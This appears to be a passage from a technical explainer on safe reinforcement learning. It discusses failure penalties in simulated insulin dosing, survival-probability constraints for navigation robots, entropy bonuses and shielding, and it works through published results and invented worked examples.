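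Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained policies for this task with SAC on the UVA/Padova simulator, which US regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials. It has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Every five minutes, the policy chooses a dose based on the last four hours of sensor readings and doses. It receives no information about meals, which vary randomly in size and timing. The reward is the negative of a risk score for the glucose level b:

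risk(b) = 10 × (3.5506 × (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))².

The risk is 0 at about 139 mg/dL and 25 at both 70 and 280, so a fall in glucose from 139 adds more risk than an equal rise. The formula printed in the paper has a slightly different constant and bracket placement, but only the version above gives the paper's stated value of 25.

### An overdose with the best return

The three policies in the next table are invented. Calculations in this section without a named source come from the formulas, not from a publication. Each test lasts ten days, or 2,880 steps. The first policy controls glucose well, with a risk of 5 per step. The second gives too little insulin and leaves glucose at 350 mg/dL, where the risk is 43 per step. The third gives an overdose that ends the episode after three hours, with a risk of 60 per step until then.

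| Policy | Steps | Return, undiscounted | Return, γ = 0.99 | With a penalty of 100,000, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good control | 2,880 | −14,400 | −500 | −500 |
| Too little insulin | 2,880 | −123,840 | −4,300 | −4,300 |
| Overdose | 36 | −2,160 | −1,820 | −72,200 |

Without discounting, the overdose has by far the best return. With γ = 0.99, good control has a higher return than the overdose, because losses more than a day ahead hardly count. But the overdose still has a higher return than too little insulin, and a policy is unlikely to control glucose well early in training. Training could therefore push the policy towards overdoses before it learns anything better.

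Fox and colleagues saw this danger and subtracted 100,000 from the reward whenever glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, which also ended the episode. Across six patients, some of whom had glucose that was hard to control, the penalty reduced the share of ten-day tests with a catastrophic failure from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent.

They also adapted policies from one patient to another. For this extra training, they removed the penalty and added 100 to every reward, which makes most steps positive. If the policy fails at step T and there is no step limit, a bonus of b per step adds

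b(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ) = b / (1 − γ) − γ^T × b / (1 − γ).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second works like a failure penalty of b / (1 − γ), which is 10,000 here, or a tenth of the original penalty. Fox and colleagues considered the larger penalty unnecessary because these policies were already stable. However, the adapted policies never failed in tests before the extra training, but failed in 0.5 per cent of them after five rounds and 0.22 per cent at the end. The researchers suspect that the policies learned to dose too aggressively, and the weaker incentive to avoid failure may have contributed.

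### Risk, time in range and failures

Fox and colleagues tested each method in 9,000 ten-day episodes, 100 for each combination of 30 patients and three training seeds. They counted an episode as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, where recovery is very unlikely. Real patients would eat to correct low glucose, but the simulated patients never did, so the failure rates are probably too high for real life. The other figures in the table are medians. PID is a simple control formula that many commercial devices use.

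| Method | Risk | Time at 70–180 | Time below 70 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8.86 | 71.7% | 1.98% | 0.12% |
| RL, trained from scratch | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| RL, adapted from another patient | 6.83 | 71.9% | 1.04% | 0.22% |
| PID with meal announcements | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.23% | 0.00% |
| RL with meal announcements | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The adapted policies had a lower risk than PID and about the same time in range, but more failures. They failed 20 times against about 11 for PID, a difference that could be due to chance and would be easy to miss in a smaller test. When Fox and colleagues looked only at the first five test seeds, which still covered more than 12 years of simulated time, the adapted policies had no failures. At a failure rate of 0.22 per cent, 450 independent episodes would produce no failures 37 per cent of the time.

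Shortening the episodes to three days reduced the failures from 20 to 5. A constant hazard would give 6 failures, so the policies weren't necessarily safer in the first three days than later.

The choice of checkpoint mattered even more. With the final checkpoint of each run, almost half of the episodes ended in failure. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest risk in a ten-day validation test reduced this to nearly a fifth. Excluding every checkpoint that had let glucose fall below 30 or rise above 1,000 mg/dL in that test, before choosing by lowest risk, cut the failure rate to 0.07 per cent. This is strong evidence for checking safety before return, as suggested for Circle.

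A policy can have a low failure rate and still control glucose poorly. One virtual adolescent could go ten days without insulin and stay below 1,000 mg/dL, so the policy could avoid the penalty without giving any. It learned to give none, and glucose was too high 97 per cent of the time. A test that counts only very low glucose as failure would give this policy a perfect survival probability, although a real person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin to live. Fox and colleagues attribute the policy's behaviour to the large gap between the penalty and the ordinary rewards, which quickly stopped it from trying other doses. Starting from another patient's policy reduced the time with high glucose to 39 per cent.

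### What newer studies measure

Time in range is still the central measure. *GUIDE* (2026) describes the main aim of glucose control as maximising time in range while limiting time above and below it. A September 2026 review, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, reports a human pilot trial in which a neural-network controller kept glucose in range 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for an established method. But time in range can hardly reveal a rare catastrophe, because one hour of dangerously low glucose in ten days lowers it by only 0.4 percentage points.

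Averages over patients may also conceal low glucose in vulnerable virtual patients, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*. Kwon, Lamp and Feng compared eight safe-RL algorithms by time in range, risk and glucose variability in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new ones. A program that forecast glucose and discouraged dangerous doses raised time in range by 13 to 14 per cent for two of the stronger algorithms.

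Some researchers also count failures, but they define failure differently. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports the share of episodes that end early because glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. *Comparing Deterministic and Stochastic Reinforcement Learning* (Timms et al.) counts any value outside 40 to 600 mg/dL as a failure. A patient whose glucose drops to 39 and recovers has failed by the second definition but survived by the first, so the failure rates aren't comparable.

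Frost and colleagues also show why testing in a simulator matters. They trained policies on recorded doses and glucose levels, then tested them on virtual patients. When they first averaged the records into two- or four-hour blocks, the trained policies did no better than the policies that had produced the records, and sometimes did worse. Yet the returns estimated from the same averaged records were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. Of 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 45 used only historical data for testing.

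### How large a penalty is enough

A designer can calculate a sufficient penalty if the rewards have known limits and the policy can avoid failure. Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, nothing happens by chance, and the policy is in a state from which it can stay safe forever. If it stays safe, its return is at least r_min / (1 − γ).

Now suppose it instead takes an action that makes failure unavoidable, and the failure comes at step n, counting that action as step 1. Its return is then at most

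r_max(1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ) − γ^(n−1) × p,

where p is the penalty. If an unavoidable failure always comes within N steps, staying safe is better whenever

p > (r_max(1 − γ^N) − r_min) / ((1 − γ) × γ^(N−1)).

In the glucose task, r_max is 0 and r_min is about −402, the reward at 10 mg/dL. With γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 40,200 if failure is immediate. Fox and colleagues used a penalty of 100,000, which is enough for failures up to 91 steps, or about seven and a half hours, after the fatal dose.

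Without discounting, the safe policy could lose 402 at each of 2,880 steps, so a penalty would have to exceed 1.16 million to be certain to be enough. A penalty of 100,000 is too small for the example policies, because the overdose then has an undiscounted return of −102,160, which is still better than the −123,840 for too little insulin.

### Penalties above the threshold

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. They call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from it forever. Their theorem assumes that the system is deterministic, rewards are bounded and discounted, and failure follows within a fixed maximum time once the system leaves the viable states. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold p\* above which any penalty is large enough to make optimal policies safe. From a viable state, a policy that maximises the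 penalised return then never fails, and its return is at least as high as that of any other policy that never fails.

Their threshold uses separate limits for the rewards in safe and unsafe states. Replacing these limits with r_min and r_max gives the bound above. The threshold is sufficient but may be higher than necessary.

A penalty far above the threshold does no harm in theory, because the best policy never incurs it. A designer can therefore choose a high enough penalty without knowing the exact threshold.

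The penalty threshold can rise steeply with the time between the fatal mistake and the failure, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off. With their settings, the penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and 13.7 if it lasts two. They therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable.

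The size of the penalty needed also depends on the ordinary reward. In a simulated satellite task, any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was 1 point at the target. When the reward subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be at least 136. The glucose reward is of this second kind because it is negative even in states from which the patient can recover.

The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may never find. In practice, a large penalty can do harm, as it did with the adolescent who received no insulin. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the values of states.

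### When the penalty becomes a price

In the glucose task, random meals and sensor errors may make it impossible for any policy to rule out failure. The penalty then becomes a price for failing. Without discounting,

mean return = mean reward before the penalty − p × (1 − S(H)),

where S(H) is again the survival probability. The return on the Goal task had the same form, with a price of 2.5. The next table compares three more invented dosing policies.

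| Policy | Reward before penalty | Failure probability | Return, p = 100,000 | Return, p = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight control | −12,000 | 1% | −13,000 | −22,000 |
| Cautious | −14,000 | 0.2% | −14,200 | −16,000 |
| Very cautious | −20,000 | 0.1% | −20,100 | −21,000 |

Tight control has the highest return at the lower penalty, and the cautious policy has the highest return at the higher one. Their returns are equal at a penalty of 2,000 / 0.008 = 250,000, which is the extra reward from tight control divided by its extra probability of failure. The very cautious policy has the highest return only when the penalty is above 6 million. A designer who will accept a failure probability of at most 0.1 per cent would need a penalty that high, but could calculate it only after measuring the policies.

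A fixed penalty p for failure does limit how often the policy with the highest return fails. If the mean rewards of any two policies differ by at most D before the penalty, that policy's failure probability exceeds the safest possible policy's by at most D/p, because otherwise its extra penalties would outweigh its extra reward. But the designer usually doesn't know how safe the safest policy is. If it fails 0.2 per cent of the time, no penalty can achieve 0.1 per cent. If it fails 0.09 per cent of the time, the penalty may have to be D/0.0001, which is 11.6 billion for the range of rewards in a ten-day glucose test. No finite penalty chosen in advance can therefore guarantee a particular survival probability in every task where that probability is achievable.

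The best policy can also jump past the target risk as the penalty changes. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example with one safe action and one that earns a reward but causes failure. The permitted risk would allow the second action 10 per cent of the time. Below a penalty of 10, the best policy always takes the risky action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same return, so training could settle on any of them. A common approach is to adjust the penalty until the policy meets its target, but in this example no penalty would reliably produce the permitted mixture.

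### Safety under noisy actions

SAC's bonus for varied behaviour complicates the choice of penalty. At each step, the bonus is the entropy of the policy's distribution over actions, multiplied by a constant α called the temperature. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and equals ln k for k equally likely actions.

With this bonus, the best policy gives every action some probability, even a fatal one. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, conclude that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe. For deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that a large enough penalty can still push the probability of each fatal action in a viable state below any chosen δ. If δ is small enough, always taking the policy's most likely action is safe. In their tests, Fox and colleagues similarly replaced random action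 selection with the mean action.

A small δ doesn't guarantee a small failure probability. A stochastic policy that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step survives 1,000 steps only 37 per cent of the time. The penalty also has to grow with the temperature, because a large entropy bonus can outweigh a fixed penalty.

The entropy bonus can make a policy safer when something disturbs its actions. Next to a cliff in a grid world, only three of the four moves are safe, so a safe policy's entropy there is at most ln 3 = 1.10, compared with ln 4 = 1.39 elsewhere. The bonus therefore favours routes further from the edge.

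Massiani and colleagues tested this on a pendulum and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The pendulum's reward rose as it leaned closer to an angle it couldn't hold, and it failed if it tipped 90 degrees from upright. They trained the policies without noise, then added a random disturbance of up to ±ε to every action in the tests. The table shows survival probabilities, averaged over 25 seeds with 100 episodes each.

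| Temperature α | Pendulum, ε = 1.0 | Pendulum, ε = 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Raising the temperature helped a great deal up to 0.8, but at 1.0 Hopper survived less often even without noise. The Hopper results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at a temperature of 1.0 and ε = 0.5. It is unclear which penalty applied to these policies, because the paper lists 500 in the text and 300 in its table of settings.

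The safer policies collected less reward. They kept the pendulum closer to upright and moved Hopper more slowly. At high temperatures, some Hopper policies stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour.

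## Navigation with a required survival probability

In insulin dosing, the designer had to choose a penalty for failure and could find the right one only by measuring the policies it produced. The designer can instead set a minimum survival probability and train for the highest return among the policies that meet it. Researchers often test this approach on navigation, where the shortest route tends to pass close to obstacles. Examples and calculations below that have no named source are invented or follow from the formulas.

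### What a cost budget controls

Most safe-RL algorithms maximise the mean return while keeping the expected cost within a budget d. The budget limits an average, so it doesn't control how the unsafe steps are spread over episodes. In the next table, two robots have each driven 100 episodes of 500 steps, and every unsafe step has a cost of 1.

| Robot | Mean cost | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
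| Brushes an obstacle for one step in every episode | 1 | 0 |
| Spends 100 steps in a forbidden area in one episode | 1 | 0.99 |

Any budget accepts both robots or rejects both.

Some of these algorithms have a guarantee that holds "with high probability", which is easy to misread. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a stated probability, every policy the algorithm runs while learning has an expected cost within the budget. That probability refers to randomness in the learning process. A single episode can still exceed the budget, according to the paper.

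As with the storeroom cart, the probability of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, because every failed episode contains at least one. When each unsafe step costs 1, a budget of d therefore guarantees

S(H) ≥ 1 − d.

A budget of 0.05 guarantees a survival probability of at least 0.95, but a budget of 1 or more provides no guarantee. The limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues set for their benchmark comparison therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum survival probability.

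Conversely, a policy that survives 95 per cent of 500-step episodes can be unsafe for at most 500 steps in each of the remaining 5 per cent, so its expected cost is at most 25. On Circle, such a policy would always meet the benchmark's limit. A policy that spends 25 steps beyond the wall in every episode would also meet it.

In Scherer's version of the tasks, where the first unsafe step ends the episode, a budget of 0.05 is exactly the same as a required survival probability of 0.95 if the algorithm doesn't discount the cost.

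### Safe for the whole episode

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put the requirement on survival itself. They maximise the mean return subject to

P(every state from step 0 to step T is safe) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure, 0.05 in their experiments.

A tight cost budget would also guarantee the required survival probability, but it would reject some good policies. A robot that fails in 4 per cent of episodes, with ten unsafe steps each time, has a survival probability of 0.96 but an expected cost of 0.4, eight times the budget of 0.05. Chen and colleagues prove that the best return under the survival requirement is at least as high as under the tight budget, and higher by at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ measures how steeply the best return would rise if the budget were looser. The tight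 budget therefore reduces the best return only slightly if safe driving is easy, but may reduce it a lot if safe driving is hard.

The requirement also changes how policies rank:

| Policy | Survival probability | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 1.00 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.96 | 12 |
| Fast | 0.80 | 18 |

Ranking by survival probability alone would again put the parked robot first. A required survival probability of 0.95 excludes the fast robot. The careful and parked robots both meet the requirement, and since survival above 0.95 does not improve the ranking, the careful robot ranks first because its return is higher.

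A tester still has to show that the careful robot meets the requirement. If its true survival probability is 0.96, the tester needs about 2,700 episodes to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming, at 95 per cent confidence, that it exceeds 0.95. The requirement also averages over start positions, so a robot that always survives from 90 per cent of them and half the time from the rest meets it exactly. It may therefore not protect people who work near the more dangerous positions.

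### How survival gets a gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters θ in the direction that increases the mean return. Increasing the survival probability in the same way requires its gradient with respect to θ, which can be derived in four steps.

1. Let G be 1 if every step of an episode is safe and 0 otherwise. The survival probability is the sum of P(episode) × G over all possible episodes.
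2. Changing θ makes some episodes more likely and others less, but it doesn't change whether a given episode was safe. Only P(episode) has a gradient.
3. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇P = P × ∇log P. The gradient of survival is therefore the average of G × ∇log P(episode), which a program can estimate by running episodes.
4. P(episode) is a product of the start probability, the probabilities of the policy's actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's part depends on θ.

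If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the result is

∇S = E[G × (∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … )],

with one term for each action up to step T − 1. The program doesn't need to know the physics of the robot. Chen and colleagues reach the same formula by working backwards from the last step, and had first published it in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

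The update makes every action in a safe episode slightly more likely but changes nothing after a failed episode, because G is then 0. Unsafe actions become rarer only because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1.

This signal almost disappears when the policy is bad. If a policy makes 100 decisions per episode, gets each right with probability 0.95 and crashes at the first mistake, it survives 0.6 per cent of episodes. The rest provide no signal, so estimating the gradient with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 17,000 episodes. If each decision is right with probability 0.999, the policy survives 90 per cent of episodes, and the same precision takes only 11.

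Real tasks are noisier than this, because a safe episode can contain bad actions. A robot that swerves towards a wall and corrects its course just in time gets the same credit for the swerve as for the correction. This is because survival credits every action with the outcome of the whole episode, while reward credits an action only with what comes after it.

Subtracting a baseline from G lets failed episodes affect learning, and the more general formula in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) allows this. If the baseline is the average survival, say 0.9, a failed episode gets a weight of −0.9 and its actions become less likely. For the policy that survives 0.6 per cent of the time, a failed episode's weight is only −0.006, so the baseline helps little in the worst case, when almost every episode fails.

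Chen and colleagues propose a different improvement, which replaces G for each action with

(1 if safe so far, otherwise 0) × P(safe for the rest of the episode, given this state and action).

An episode that fails at step 150 then still provides information about the first 149 steps. The second factor has to be learned. In the navigation task, it was a curve that rose from 0 to 1 with distance to the nearest obstacle, and training fitted two numbers that set its shape. The distance has to be measured after the action, because otherwise every action from a given position would get the same weight and the updates would cancel out on average. The paper doesn't specify when it measures the distance.

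### Finding the price of failure

Training now has two gradients, one for return and one for survival. The update adds them, with the survival gradient multiplied by a number λ. This multiplier works like the failure penalty in insulin dosing, except that the program adjusts it after every episode:

new λ = λ − η × (G − (1 − δ)), but never below 0.

The step size η was 0.002 in the navigation task. With a required survival probability of 0.95, a safe episode lowers λ by 0.0001 and a failure raises it by 0.0019, so one failure cancels out 19 safe episodes. λ therefore tends to rise, giving safety more weight, when the policy fails more than once in 20 episodes, and to fall, giving return more weight, when it fails less often. The designer chooses the required survival probability and doesn't have to guess a value for λ.

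λ can adjust slowly. Starting from 0, it takes over 5,000 failed episodes to reach 10. Chen and colleagues prove only that survival averaged over all the policies produced during training eventually reaches 0.95. If training alternated between policies that survive 100 and 90 per cent of the time, this average would be 0.95, but the final policy could be the one with 90 per cent survival. The proof also assumes that the program almost fully optimises the policy before each change of λ, but in the experiments it made only one small update. Any policy intended for deployment therefore needs its own test.

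### Navigation, landing and driving

In the navigation task, an agent crosses a square 10 units wide to reach a goal in one corner, avoiding five obstacles. It chooses a velocity at each of 20 steps and loses reward according to its squared distance from the goal. Chen and colleagues trained each version of their method for 250,000 episodes in five independent runs. The running average of survival approached 0.95 with both versions. The value of λ settled at about 20 with the simple gradient and about 10 with the improved one, which also converged faster and varied less between runs.

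They then fixed the weight on safety at a range of values and tested each resulting policy for 500 episodes. Safer policies earned less return, whether the safety reward was for individual safe steps or whole safe episodes. At the same survival probability, rewarding whole episodes generally gave the higher return. A second version with one large obstacle, 100 steps and a simpler policy showed the same pattern.

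In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly. The researchers counted any speed above 0.9 as a failure and tested each of ten training runs on 200 episodes.

| Training | Survival probability |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Cost budget | 89.0% |
| Survival requirement, simple gradient | 93.3% |
| Survival requirement, improved gradient | 95.3% |

Only the last method met the 95 per cent survival requirement on average, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained policies. The comparison with the cost budget is less clear, because a policy that kept to the tight budget would have survived at least 95 per cent of the time. Either the budget was looser or the trained policies exceeded it.

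They also used an earlier version of the Goal task, from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Training | Point: return | Point: safety | Car: return | Car: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| Cost budget | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| Survival requirement | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

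With Car, the survival requirement reduced return far less than the cost budget did. Under the cost budget, safety averaged 89.38 per cent with a standard deviation of 29.81, nearly the largest possible for that average. Nine runs at about 99 per cent and one at 0 would produce these figures. If that happened, the typical run was as safe under the budget as under the survival requirement, and one failed run accounts for the difference between the averages.

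### When only a passive policy qualifies

The whole-episode signal worked less well in the next comparison. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used 200-step episodes in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a similar benchmark, and again required a survival probability of 0.95. They added a compromise in which each step earns the safety bonus λ only if that step and the five before it were all safe. The policy can therefore learn from partly safe episodes, but it loses up to six bonuses, rather than one, for a single unsafe step. The value of λ still rises or falls according to whether the whole episode was safe.

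The table gives return and survival for four of the six tasks. Ball and Car are robots. In Run, they follow a corridor while staying under a speed limit. Reach resembles the Goal task.

| Task | Every safe step counts | Whole episode | Six-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Run | 374, 0.60 | 3, 0.61 | 380, 0.87 |
| Ball, Circle | 103, 0.63 | 18, 0.81 | 143, 0.84 |
| Car, Circle | 55, 0.75 | 27, 0.96 | 64, 0.82 |
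| Car, Reach | 1.18, 0.89 | 0.01, 0.97 | 1.69, 0.88 |

Chen and Paternain conclude that the window gives the best overall trade-off. It raised both return and survival in most tasks, but never reached the required survival probability of 0.95. Only two of the 18 constrained results across the six tasks reached 0.95, and both used the whole-episode signal.

One of them is Car on Reach, where the robot made almost no net progress towards its goals. Applied strictly, the requirement would rank this nearly passive policy first, because it disqualifies both alternatives. The requirement therefore guards against passive policies only if training also finds an active one that qualifies. A minimum return, as suggested for the Goal task, would show that no policy here was good enough. In Ball on Run, the whole-episode policy also achieved almost nothing, but it failed in 39 per cent of episodes.

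Mestres and colleagues likewise report that the all-or-nothing constraint tends to stall learning. They instead train with a tight cost budget and add a small cost near the edge of the safe region. In simulation, they trained a humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below 0.4 metres, and it broke this limit less often than robots trained with two established constrained methods. Plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task. The learned skills also worked on a real humanoid, and a drone trained the same way avoided obstacles in a real arena.

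Their method discounts the cost, which weakens its link to survival. They prove that the survival probability is at least 1 − δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^k over the steps k of the episode. For 500 steps and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.935 with γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99, a failure late in the episode adds very little to the discounted cost. κ is then about 30, and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. They also acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of the assumptions behind their proofs.

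### Using up the permitted failures

A policy gets no extra reward for surviving more often than required, and sometimes it can increase its return by failing deliberately. For example, suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, so its return is −16 for a completed trip and −1 for driving straight into a wall. If it survives 99 per cent of episodes by driving carefully and the requirement is 95 per cent, it can crash in another 4 per cent of episodes and raise its average return by 0.6 per episode.

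*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) demonstrates this effect. In its simplest test, which used 1,000 simulations, the standard formulation had an average cost of 0.96 in unsafe runs and 16.38 in safe runs. The overall average of 9.84 implies that about 42 per cent of runs were unsafe, a failure rate far too high for a real robot.

The proposed remedy is to optimise only the cost of the safe runs, so that a low-cost failure no longer improves the score. The average cost of unsafe runs then rose to 6.85, while that of safe runs hardly changed, at 16.23. The policy still failed about as often, but the optimisation no longer favoured failures for their low cost. This problem arises in tasks such as insulin dosing, but not in reinforcement learning with a reward for progress, where failing early usually loses reward.

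### How long a violation lasts

The survival requirement treats a brief contact and a long violation alike. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that distinguishes the two. For each episode, they divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these maxima over the batches. The measure describes behaviour during training, when a policy has to explore. In their example, two paths around a forbidden area have similar total costs, but one stays inside the area for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three.

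The new measure can reverse how survival ranks the two robots at the start of this section's first table. The robot that brushes an obstacle in every episode scores 1/500 = 0.002. The other scores 100/500 = 0.2 in its one bad episode, assuming the unsafe steps were consecutive, and 0 in the rest. With ten episodes per batch, its average is 0.02, ten times worse than the first robot's.

But with one episode per batch, both average 0.002, so the batch size affects the result. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, two of the five algorithms collected at least ten episodes per training round, while the other three collected one. If each round counts as a batch, the first two score higher for the same driving. The measure also ignores how deep into the forbidden area a robot goes. It adds little in Scherer's tasks, where the longest run can't exceed 1.

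The requirement can also account for severity. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) sets a cost budget and a permitted probability of exceeding it. With a budget of 10 unsafe steps and a permitted probability of 0.5 per cent, the robot that always brushes an obstacle passes, and the one that spends 100 steps in a forbidden area once in 100 episodes fails. With a budget of 0, the rule becomes an ordinary survival requirement. The policy may depend on the history of the episode, so a robot that has used most of its budget can drive more carefully, as it should.

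Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability of any future violation from each state. Where the robot can stay safe, their method maximises return without violations. Where it can't, the method minimises total cost, which reflects the severity of violations, and tries to return the robot to a state from which safety is possible. A robot that has already violated a constraint therefore still has an incentive to leave the unsafe region quickly, which a pure survival requirement doesn't provide.

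### Requiring arrival, or checking every action

In a task with a destination, the designer can require arrival as well as safety, which rules out policies that stay safe by never moving. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires at least a chosen probability that the agent reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state, and minimises cost among the policies that meet this requirement.

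The method learns a lower bound on this probability, but discounting makes the bound too low. The bound is roughly the true probability multiplied by the average of γ^T, where T is the arrival step of a successful episode. With γ = 0.99, a robot that succeeds in 95 per cent of episodes, taking 200 steps each time, gets a bound of only 0.13. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the bound by an estimate of the average of γ^T. Because the relationship is approximate, the corrected value is useful for training but is no longer a proven lower bound.

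Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a simple backup controller to keep the system safe instead of relying on the policy to learn safety. Before each action, their program estimates the probability that the backup controller could still return the system to a region known to be safe. If that probability is too low, the backup controller takes over. To keep the total risk within 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, the program can allow a risk of 0.005 per cent at each step, since the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the risks at each step.

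This guarantee holds for every permitted start state, not just on average, however badly the neural network behaves. It requires a backup controller, a region in which that controller is known to keep the system safe, and a well-calibrated model of how the system moves. These requirements are realistic for balancing a pole on a cart. For a robot among people who move unpredictably, finding such a controller and region may be harder than training the policy.
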